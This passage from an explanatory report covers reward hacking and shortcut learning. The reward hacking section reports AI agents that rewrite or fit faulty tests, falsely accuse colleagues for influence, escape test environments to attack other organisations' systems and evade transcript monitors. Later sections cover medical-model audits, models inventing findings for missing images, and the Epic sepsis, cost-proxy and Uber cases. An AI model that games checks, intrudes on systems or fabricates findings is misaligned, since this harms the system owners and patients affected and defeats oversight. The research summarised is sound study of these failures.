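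The wider effects were uneven. Golechha and colleagues' models that hacked after training on the documents averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% across six tests of misaligned behaviour. Most of the 12.8% score came from one test, in which the model can gain influence by falsely accusing a human colleague. That model did so 65% of the time, but misbehaved in no more than 5.5% of cases on any other test. Two of the models had already become more misaligned from training on the documents, before they learned to hack, so hacking can't account for all of the increase.

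Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it to pass the faulty tests in ImpossibleBench's 103 algorithm problems, with hints about how to exploit them. The model's average score on ten measures of misalignment rose as it began to exploit the tests, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to do so.

In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a different pattern in a much larger model in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained the model on 80 of the company's environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. But the trained model appeared aligned in tests that had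 no clear grader or in which no misbehaviour would earn a reward. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research.

The broad misalignment in the first Anthropic study should show up in many kinds of test, but the narrower reward-seeking in the second is easy to miss because ordinary tests of a model's character offer no reward. Qi and colleagues consider reward hacking in training a plausible factor in recent security incidents, including the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. They call that conclusion tentative, and reproducing similar behaviour in a simulation does not show what caused the real attack.

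### Do the tests invite the exploits?

A critic can object that these experiments make exploits unusually attractive. ImpossibleBench leaves an agent no honest way to pass. Golechha and colleagues described the exploits to their models, as did Jose and Stastny, and Qi and colleagues chose environments because they were exploitable. Results obtained under these conditions don't show how often agents exploit ordinary tasks.

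The objection is right about the rates. ImpossibleBench measures how often an agent cheats when a test contradicts the task, not how often it cheats in general. If one real task in fifty had such a test and an agent cheated on half of those, it would cheat on 1% of its tasks for this reason. Small changes in wording also change the rates greatly, and METR believes its own instructions can influence how often models cheat.

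The claim that the behaviour occurs only in artificial traps is less convincing. METR's tasks could be solved honestly, and GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated on enough of them to ruin the measurement. Zhong and colleagues also ran automated monitors on transcripts from the original, solvable software tasks. They read some of the flagged transcripts, and most of those did contain cheating.

Agents can also harm real systems outside the test. In 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations in which it believed the model could have had internet access. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in a later search. All four happened during evaluations, so they don't show how often this happens in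 ordinary use by customers either. But the harm to the people who ran the affected systems was a negative externality.

Test results like these are good evidence that an agent will exploit a fault when it encounters one. To estimate the risk in ordinary use, researchers would also have to measure how often real tasks contain such faults and what the agent can access when they do.

### Repairing the task

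The most direct remedy is to remove the exploits from the training environment. When Jose and Stastny closed the known exploits in theirs, the models trained there showed less misalignment than the ones that had learned to hack. This remedy requires someone to find every exploit first, and Qi and colleagues expect that to become harder as models improve.

Zhong and colleagues tried several fixes that don't require a list of exploits. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but also made the agent worse at the honest versions of the tasks. Giving the agent read-only access to the tests restored its honest performance and stopped it from rewriting them, but it could still write code to fit the tests.

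Letting agents flag a faulty task for a human and end their attempt greatly reduced cheating in some models. On the conflicting software repairs, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Feedback on failed tests helps an agent correct its work, but it also helps the agent fit a bad test. When agents could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%, while honest performance rose from 80% to 83%.

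Language models assigned to monitor the transcripts detected 86 to 89% of the cheating on algorithm problems, but only 42 to 65% of it on the software repairs.

### Changing the reward

Yang and colleagues corrected the reward instead. During training, a second language model judged whether each use of a tool was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 for every unnecessary one. A correct answer earned 0.5 instead of 1 after one needless search, and nothing after two. The search rate on maths problems dropped to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and the agent's accuracy did not fall. However, the reported results for this penalty come only from maths problems, where an agent that had stopped searching would do just as well. The judge's opinion is another proxy, which a more capable agent might learn to influence.

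Many language models are trained on rewards from a second model, called a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. If people often prefer answers that are long or agree with the user, the reward model can learn length or agreement as a shortcut, and the language model then learns to be wordy or flattering. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats this kind of reward hacking as ordinary shortcut learning in the reward model.

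Let m be the reward for the preferred answer minus the reward for the rejected one. Standard training minimises −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is the logistic loss from the earlier worked example. Ye and colleagues change it to

−ln σ(m − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σⱼ ρⱼ².

K is close to 1 if the two answers are alike in the listed cues, such as length and tone, and close to 0 if they differ greatly. For example, with λ₁ = 1 and m = 2, training scales the model's update by 0.27 for two equally long answers and by 0.12 for two answers of very different lengths. The model therefore learns more from comparisons in which length can't explain the preference. In the second term, ρⱼ is the correlation between the reward and cue j across a batch of answers, so the penalty grows as the reward correlates more strongly with any listed cue.

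Ye and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy on preference data unlike the training data and reduced reliance on shortcuts in the language models trained with it. Someone still has to list the cues, as with reweighting groups of bird pictures. The second term also assumes that a good reward should be unrelated to those cues. Some answers are longer because they are more complete, and the penalty discourages the reward model from using that link too.

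### Changing the instructions

Instructions given to an agent in use can reduce cheating. On the conflicting algorithm problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% of the time under a strict one to stop and report faulty tests. The strict instruction lowered o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. The effect was much weaker on the software repairs, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

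In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting this particular environment is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but developers hope it doesn't also become a system that defies them, because they allowed the hacking.

According to Jose and Stastny, inoculation was the most reliable of the remedies in Anthropic's 2025 study at preventing wider misalignment. It also worked in their experiment, where the inoculated models hacked but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. The difference may be due to the models, the environments or the exact wording, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

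Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the idea beforehand, so that developers would not have to change the instructions in later training. They trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model described hacking favourably and defended that view when challenged. But once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. In this experiment, the model's stated opinion of hacking did not predict how learning to hack would change it. They tested only one model and a fairly small collection of documents, so a larger effort might succeed.

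## Audits of medical models

The best-documented shortcuts in unaltered data come from medicine. Hospitals keep large collections of images with written reports, which researchers can compare across hospitals. Most audits test research models on stored data, whereas the investigations of sepsis alerts and cost-based risk scores examined systems in live use. Tests on stored data can show that a model makes errors that would harm a patient, but they don't record injuries.

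Auditors mainly use four tests:

- Run the model on data from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. A drop in accuracy may also reflect different patients, equipment or labelling.
- Cover or change part of the image, such as a printed marker, and check whether the output changes while the disease stays the same.
- Split the patients by a suspected cue and measure accuracy within each group, which is called stratified evaluation. If everyone in a group has the same value of the cue, the model can't use it to tell them apart.
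- Remove the image altogether. Any accuracy above guessing must then come from something else.

Many of these studies report a model's AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

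### Asthma and pneumonia

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a 1990s project in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, which learned readable rules, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients.

The records supported this rule because doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia and usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate. The model couldn't separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the care. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to admit, patients with asthma could have lost this treatment, and more of them could have died.

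The project also produced a more accurate neural network, but nobody could read its rules, and the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients. A test at another hospital might not have exposed the problem, because doctors there would probably have given patients with asthma the same extra care.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained networks on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and tested each network on new patients. The table gives the AUC for detecting pneumonia.

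| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When the researchers pooled the test images from NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on both scored 0.931, far higher than it scored at either hospital separately. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A network can do well on the pooled images by recognising the hospital and rating every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule that did only this, ignoring the lungs, would score 0.861.

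The networks could easily have used that rule. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the markers that technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right.

To check whether the pneumonia networks used this shortcut, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. When the rate was 5% at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the two hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop in performance at a new hospital, because only the link between hospital and disease had changed.

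The external comparison is weaker because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, which gives the score of 0.815 a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. Also, people labelled the Indiana images, while software extracted the labels from reports at the other two sites. The shortcut made the network trained on both hospitals look better than it was, but that network still had the highest score in Indiana, so there is no sign that pooling the data made it worse for patients there.

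A hospital might buy such a network because of its score of 0.931 and trust it too much. A patient with pneumonia whose X-ray resembles those from a hospital with few cases could then go home untreated.

### Watermarks, pen marks and chest drains

The same problem appeared in networks for detecting COVID-19. Researchers working quickly had often combined X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source with X-rays of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reported that such networks did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals, and traced part of their output to text markers and other features outside the lungs. A missed case could harm both the patient and anyone who then shared a ward with them.

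In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a different cue, the pen marks that doctors often draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole before removing it. A network might associate the ink with melanoma, so they compared a network's output for the same moles with and without marks. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later study, reports that the marks led the network to rate several benign moles as more dangerous and significantly reduced the share of benign moles that it cleared. Patients with harmless moles might have unnecessary surgery as a result. The later study kept photographs with pen marks in its own data because it compared two stages of melanoma, and every lesion needed removal anyway.

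In a collapsed lung, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a tube to drain the air. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a public X-ray collection in 2020 and found that most patients labelled with a collapsed lung already had a drain. The network they tested was much better at detecting the condition in patients with a drain than in those without. Its average score therefore came largely from patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, while its errors were concentrated among untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

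Researchers found the X-ray watermarks and chest drains by inspecting the data manually, as Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. In more recent audits, researchers have tried to search more systematically.

### Predicting mutations from tissue slides

A biomarker is a measurable property of a tumour, such as a gene mutation, that can help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories usually detect it with a genetic test or a special stain. Several research groups have trained networks to predict biomarkers from ordinary tissue slides instead, which would be faster and cheaper.

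In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) audited such models at the University of Warwick, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They first looked for biomarkers that occur together, or exclude each other, more often than expected by chance. They then split the patients by one biomarker and measured how well a model predicted the other. They also split patients by the number of mutations in the tumour and by its grade, which describes how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope.

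The audit found that accuracy often depended on these other variables. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* for the study gives detailed results for TP53, a gene often mutated in cancer. Two models used features from TITAN, a large network that was first trained on 330,000 slides and their pathology reports. The researchers trained both models on endometrial tumours from one public collection and tested them on tumours from another. The table gives the AUC.

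| Model | First collection, all tumours | First collection, high-grade only | Second collection, all tumours | Second collection, high-grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts only TP53 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Another TP53 model scored 0.70 on high-grade tumours in the first collection and 0.36 on those in the second, which is worse than guessing. Dawood and colleagues attribute the decline to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in the first collection and less frequent in the second. This can't be the whole explanation, because all the tumours in that comparison were high-grade. The model must have ranked them by finer differences in appearance, which the audit doesn't identify.

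A lower score within one grade also doesn't prove that a model has learned only the grade. If grade helps predict a mutation, any model that uses it will score lower when all the tumours have the same grade. In breast cancer, the score for predicting TP53 mutations fell from 0.84 overall to about 0.73 when the researchers trained and tested separate models within each grade. Some of that drop may come from the smaller training sets, and 0.73 is well above chance. The remaining accuracy could come from the mutation's own effect on the tissue or from another cue that nobody has isolated.

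One reviewer suspected that the differences came from mixing varied groups of patients. Dawood and colleagues repeated the breast cancer analysis on 717 white patients and saw the same pattern. The score for the oestrogen receptor, another biomarker, was 0.85 overall but 0.66 in the lowest grade. This makes race an unlikely explanation, though patients can differ in many other ways.

The most practical baseline for these models is tumour grade, which pathologists already assess. The University of Warwick's March 2026 press release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, reports that the models were just over 80% accurate on certain prediction tasks and that grade alone was around 75% accurate, so most of the accuracy on those tasks was available without a neural network.

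*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* reviews 110 studies and concludes, more optimistically, that together they support the idea that ordinary slides contain hidden molecular information. The two positions are compatible because a slide that shows the grade contains some information about mutations, but a doctor choosing a drug needs to know about one particular mutation.

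In colorectal cancer, tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), which results from faulty DNA repair, often also have a mutation in the gene BRAF. Patients with MSI tend to respond to drugs that help the immune system attack the tumour, while doctors treat the BRAF mutation with drugs that block its effects. A model that confuses the two can score well overall and still point to the wrong treatment, especially for patients who have only one of them.

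### When a correlated cue is useful

A developer could reply that a correlated cue is still worth using. Fayyaz Minhas, who led the Warwick study, compared using these models to judging a restaurant by the queue outside, and called the queue a useful shortcut. If a hospital can't afford a genetic test for every patient, it could start with the patients the model scores highest. Dawood and colleagues accept this use if a laboratory test confirms the result.

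Confirmatory testing, however, catches only false positives, because nobody orders the test for patients with low scores. When a model relies on MSI to predict BRAF mutations, the patients it misses are likely to be those with a BRAF mutation but no MSI. The hospital would need to test a sample of low-scoring patients to estimate how many it was missing.

The cue must also add to what doctors know, and they already have the grade from the pathology report. One reviewer asked why a cancer doctor would accept a prediction that is right 90% of the time when a direct test exists. Dawood and colleagues agreed that current models should not replace such tests, and suggested using the models where tissue is scarce or to decide which patients to test first.

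Whether a cue is useful also depends on how people use the prediction. The asthma rule would have been fine for forecasting how many pneumonia patients would die under a hospital's existing care, but it was dangerous for deciding who should receive that care. This is a reason to approve a model for a particular use at a particular kind of hospital, and to repeat the audit when either changes.

### Answers about images that are missing

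Newer medical tools often let users upload a scan and ask a question about it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, such as which type of fracture is visible in an X-ray, and sent them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without any image. On average, the models described details of the non-existent image more than 60% of the time, without expressing any doubt. When the researchers added instructions like those developers commonly use in tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

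The invented findings were often alarming. For each of five kinds of image, the team asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times without providing the image. "Normal" and refusals to diagnose were among the most frequent answers, but diseases were more common in total, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload failed unnoticed, a healthy person could undergo urgent tests, and a sick person could receive a reassuring answer about a scan that the model never processed.

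Asadi and colleagues then ran standard tests of image understanding without the images. MicroVQA covers microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM covers medical cases. Each question has five possible answers, so guessing gives about 20% accuracy. The table shows accuracy, with the middle column calculated from the reported numbers of correct answers.

| Test and model | With images | Without images | With images, after removing compromised questions |
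|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |

Without the images, the models clearly did better than guessing, but some of the preprint's summary figures make the problem look larger than it is. Asadi and colleagues report that models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images, but that ratio includes lucky guesses. For GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, the ratio is 71%, but subtracting the score expected from guessing (20%) from both accuracies lowers it to 57%. Another medical test in the study has only yes-or-no questions, so a model can get half right by guessing. The preprint also claims that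 every model gained less from the images than it scored without them. The table's counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this on both tests, although they may come from a separate run.

The last column shows scores after B-Clean, a procedure that discards every question that any of the three models answered correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA-MM. Three models guessing independently would remove about 49% of the questions by chance. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below the level of guessing because the procedure keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, and a model that makes little use of the image will often repeat its wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues recommend using these scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

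In a further experiment, a small text-only model was trained on questions from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it outperformed the leading models that were given the images, and it scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The model can't diagnose anyone, because it never receives an X-ray. Its success shows that many answers can be inferred from the wording and structure of the questions. The comparison is a poor measure of the radiologists' skill, since unlike the model, they had not practised on hundreds of thousands of questions from the test.

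Removing the image shows that a model can answer without it, but not that it ignores an image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images. Testing with substitute images also helps. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a model answered "pituitary gland" whether it was given the relevant scan, an unrelated image or a blank one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) also compares answers with and without the image, but treats a match only as indirect evidence, because the output alone can't show whether the model used the image.

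The study was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* reported on it, and newer models may behave differently. Hospital staff can still run the basic test before relying on a tool, by submitting some questions without images and checking that it prompts them for the missing file.

### Looking for risky cues before training

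Developers can run a stratified evaluation only on a trained model, and they have to repeat it for each new one. Drenkow and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed checking the data first. Their method, G-AUDIT, gives two scores to every recorded attribute of the data, such as a patient's age or the year a photograph was taken.

The first score, utility, measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y:

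MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose two clinics each supply half of a set of skin photographs, and 90% of the lesions from one clinic are malignant but 10% from the other. Knowing the clinic reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the utility is 0.53. If half of the lesions at each clinic were malignant, the utility would be zero. Drenkow and colleagues also rescale the score and correct it for chance.

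A cue is risky only if a model can extract it from the input. The second score, detectability, therefore measures how well a separate network can predict the attribute from the image, text or table. In the example, this network could also use a shortcut, predicting the clinic by recognising malignant lesions. When the disease determines what the image looks like, the researchers therefore train one network on malignant lesions and another on benign ones.

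They applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The image's original size was easy to detect even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. Size is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic, which also leave other traces in the image. An audit that checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three riskiest attributes. The zero for skin colour means only that it doesn't predict malignancy in this collection. A model could still do worse on dark skin if it was trained on too few examples of it.

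Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much a utility as small as 0.05 could reduce a model's performance. They added an artificial mark with that utility to the images, trained a model, and then reversed the link between the mark and the disease in the test. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was always visible and the link was completely reversed.

In records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, used to predict death, easily detectable attributes included ventilator use, certain drugs and a missing temperature reading. All of these depend partly on staff decisions, as in the asthma case. Ventilator use is a reasonable sign of severe illness if the hospital only wants a forecast, but it is misleading if the forecast will help decide who gets a ventilator. Drenkow and colleagues leave this distinction to medical experts, since it can't be drawn from the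 scores.

G-AUDIT's scores describe the data, not a trained model, but some evidence suggests they are a useful guide. In the intensive-care data, attributes with high detectability were easier to recover from the internal features of a model trained to predict death. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version, compared its scores with results from hundreds of trained models and reported that the method reliably found even nearly invisible artificial cues.

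### Cues that nobody thinks to test

Drenkow and colleagues say that their method, G-AUDIT, would have found the X-ray watermarks and chest drains automatically, but it could have done so only if the data recorded which images contained them. Hospitals routinely store a patient's age and sex, but someone usually has to look through the images to note a drain or a pen mark. G-AUDIT also scores each attribute separately, so it can miss two attributes that predict the label only together.

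Stratified evaluation has the same limitation, since the Warwick team could split patients by grade and BRAF only because both were in the data. Experts who look for new cues tend to notice familiar ones, a bias that *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* describes as a key challenge. That study grouped image patches by appearance to find out what its models had learned. Most groups matched known biology, but the models classified most patches from mucinous tumours, a rare type, as lacking hormone receptors, which most such tumours have. Patients with these tumours could miss out on hormone treatment. The study did not establish the cause, but suggests that it may be too few training examples or uneven staining.

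An auditor can test a model at a new hospital, or with the image removed from its input, without naming a cue in advance. These tests are therefore better at finding unexpected cues, though an auditor learns little from them about what caused a failure. A new hospital may also have the same cue. If every hospital in an external test marks the skin beside suspicious moles, or treats collapsed lungs with chest drains before taking the X-ray, a model that relies on the ink or the tube will pass at all of them.

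## Investigations of deployed civilian systems

Tests on stored data leave out what people do with a system. A doctor may ignore an alert, a driver may look away from the road, and a company may switch off a safeguard. To explain why someone was harmed, an investigator therefore has to separate what the software learned from what its makers and users did. Three well-documented cases involve systems in use in American hospitals or on a public road. In a fourth, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's servers.

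### The sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and doctors try to treat it early. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, built a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic defined sepsis using the codes that hospitals enter for billing, and trained the model to predict sepsis under that definition.

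In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model, which hundreds of hospitals already had, on the records of 27,697 University of Michigan patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Missed patients could be harmed if staff took the absence of an alert as evidence against sepsis, and false alarms could harm patients in general by taking up staff time.

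Epic disputed the study, as Kat Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers replied that Epic's analysis used a different definition of when sepsis begins but was not wrong. They considered billing codes alone too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Hospitals enter these codes to get paid, not to record when a patient fell ill, so the codes are a proxy for the onset of sepsis.

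The model was suspected of using a shortcut because some of its inputs depend on staff decisions, as in the intensive-care records. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics, and a model that responds to those orders can predict the diagnosis without adding to what the doctor already knows. A low AUC is not in itself evidence of a shortcut.

In 2024, Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested this by discarding late predictions. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing, when they also discarded scores from after clinicians had started to act on suspected sepsis.

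This is strong evidence that the alert added little to what doctors already knew, but weaker evidence of how the model produced its scores. Patients are also less ill in the hours before anyone suspects sepsis, which would make prediction harder for any model. Settling the question would require deleting the orders from a record, leaving the patient's vital signs unchanged, and checking whether the score changed. Wiens said only that her team suspected that the inputs encoded the clinicians' suspicions.

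Epic has since changed the model. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that the new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders, and that Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own data first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested version 2 at four health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. The AUC dropped only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers measured the model against the moment clinicians recognised sepsis, as shown by orders for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. For patients it flagged correctly, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that moment, depending on the site, but at one site about a quarter of those alerts came no earlier than that moment.

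The result of such a test depends on which order counts as the first sign of suspicion. In another 2026 study of a sepsis model, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, discarding predictions made after the orders for cultures and antibiotics made little or no difference, but discarding those made after the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75 under one common definition of sepsis. Doctors often order a lactate test when they are still unsure, so the stricter cut-off is probably closer to when an alert would help.

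The way researchers count predictions matters even more. Version 2 scores each patient many times, and most studies keep only the highest score before sepsis begins. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with counting every score, using data from 31,951 hospital stays. Keeping only the highest score gave an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of positive predictions were correct. Counting every score gave an AUC of 0.62, and 4% of positive predictions were correct. The 4% figure applies to a nurse who responds to a single high score.

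The evidence that the model followed treatment is fairly strong for the first version and much weaker for the second. The second version is clearly better at ranking patients, but staff may still face many false alerts.

### A risk score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. They often choose these patients using commercial software that scores everyone's risk. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, comparing its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

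The software was designed to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost rises with illness because sick people need more care, but it also depends on access to care. Black patients in the United States face more obstacles to care and receive less of it. At the same level of illness, the Black patients in the study cost about $1,800 a year less than the white patients. A model that predicts cost perfectly will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient, even if, like this software, it does not take race as an input.

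The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their score was in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a programme that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The original selection harmed patients who stayed below the threshold and didn't get the extra care.

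The researchers had unusually strong evidence for the cause because they could change the objective and keep everything else the same. They trained new models on the same inputs, one to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model.

The researchers worked with the software's maker, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new score that combined predictions of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

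The improved proxy still makes patients who seldom see a doctor look healthier than they are, because a chronic condition appears in the records only after someone diagnoses it. The study measured who qualified for help but not how many people became sicker without it.

The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so it had learned the rule its objective specified rather than a shortcut. The fault was the choice of cost as a proxy, as in the theorems about incomplete objectives. A test at a new hospital would have missed this fault if it had checked only the cost predictions. The remedy was to choose another proxy instead of changing how the model learned.

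### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the car's recorded data and a playback of what its sensors had detected.

The driving software had to follow a mapped route while avoiding collisions, so it sorted each object it detected into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other", and predicted where the object would go. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the software's labels and predictions for Herzberg as the car approached her at about 45 mph.

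| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |

None of these predicted paths crossed the car's. The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive.

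The unstable labels are the only failing in the record that might have come from the software's training. Perhaps the training data contained few people pushing bicycles at night, or the software relied on some cue, such as a crosswalk, that was missing here. But the unstable labels don't prove that it learned a shortcut. To test for one, an investigator would have to replay the scene with the bicycle removed or a crosswalk added and see whether the label changed.

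The software's other failings came from rules that engineers had written. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and began predicting again, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.

According to the NTSB, Uber's software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, whereas it predicted that vehicles would follow their lane. It could still predict from a pedestrian's speed that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. It never gave Herzberg that label, so it could not predict her crossing this way. Many accounts describe a broader gap. Smart Cities Dive, for example, wrote that the car did not stop because Uber had not programmed it to react to jaywalkers.

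Another rule made the software wait one second before acting if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake up to those limits only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

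A car braking within those limits from 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. When the software labelled Herzberg a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car could in principle still have stopped. It no longer could by the time the software detected the emergency. The one-second delay then used up most of the remaining time, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

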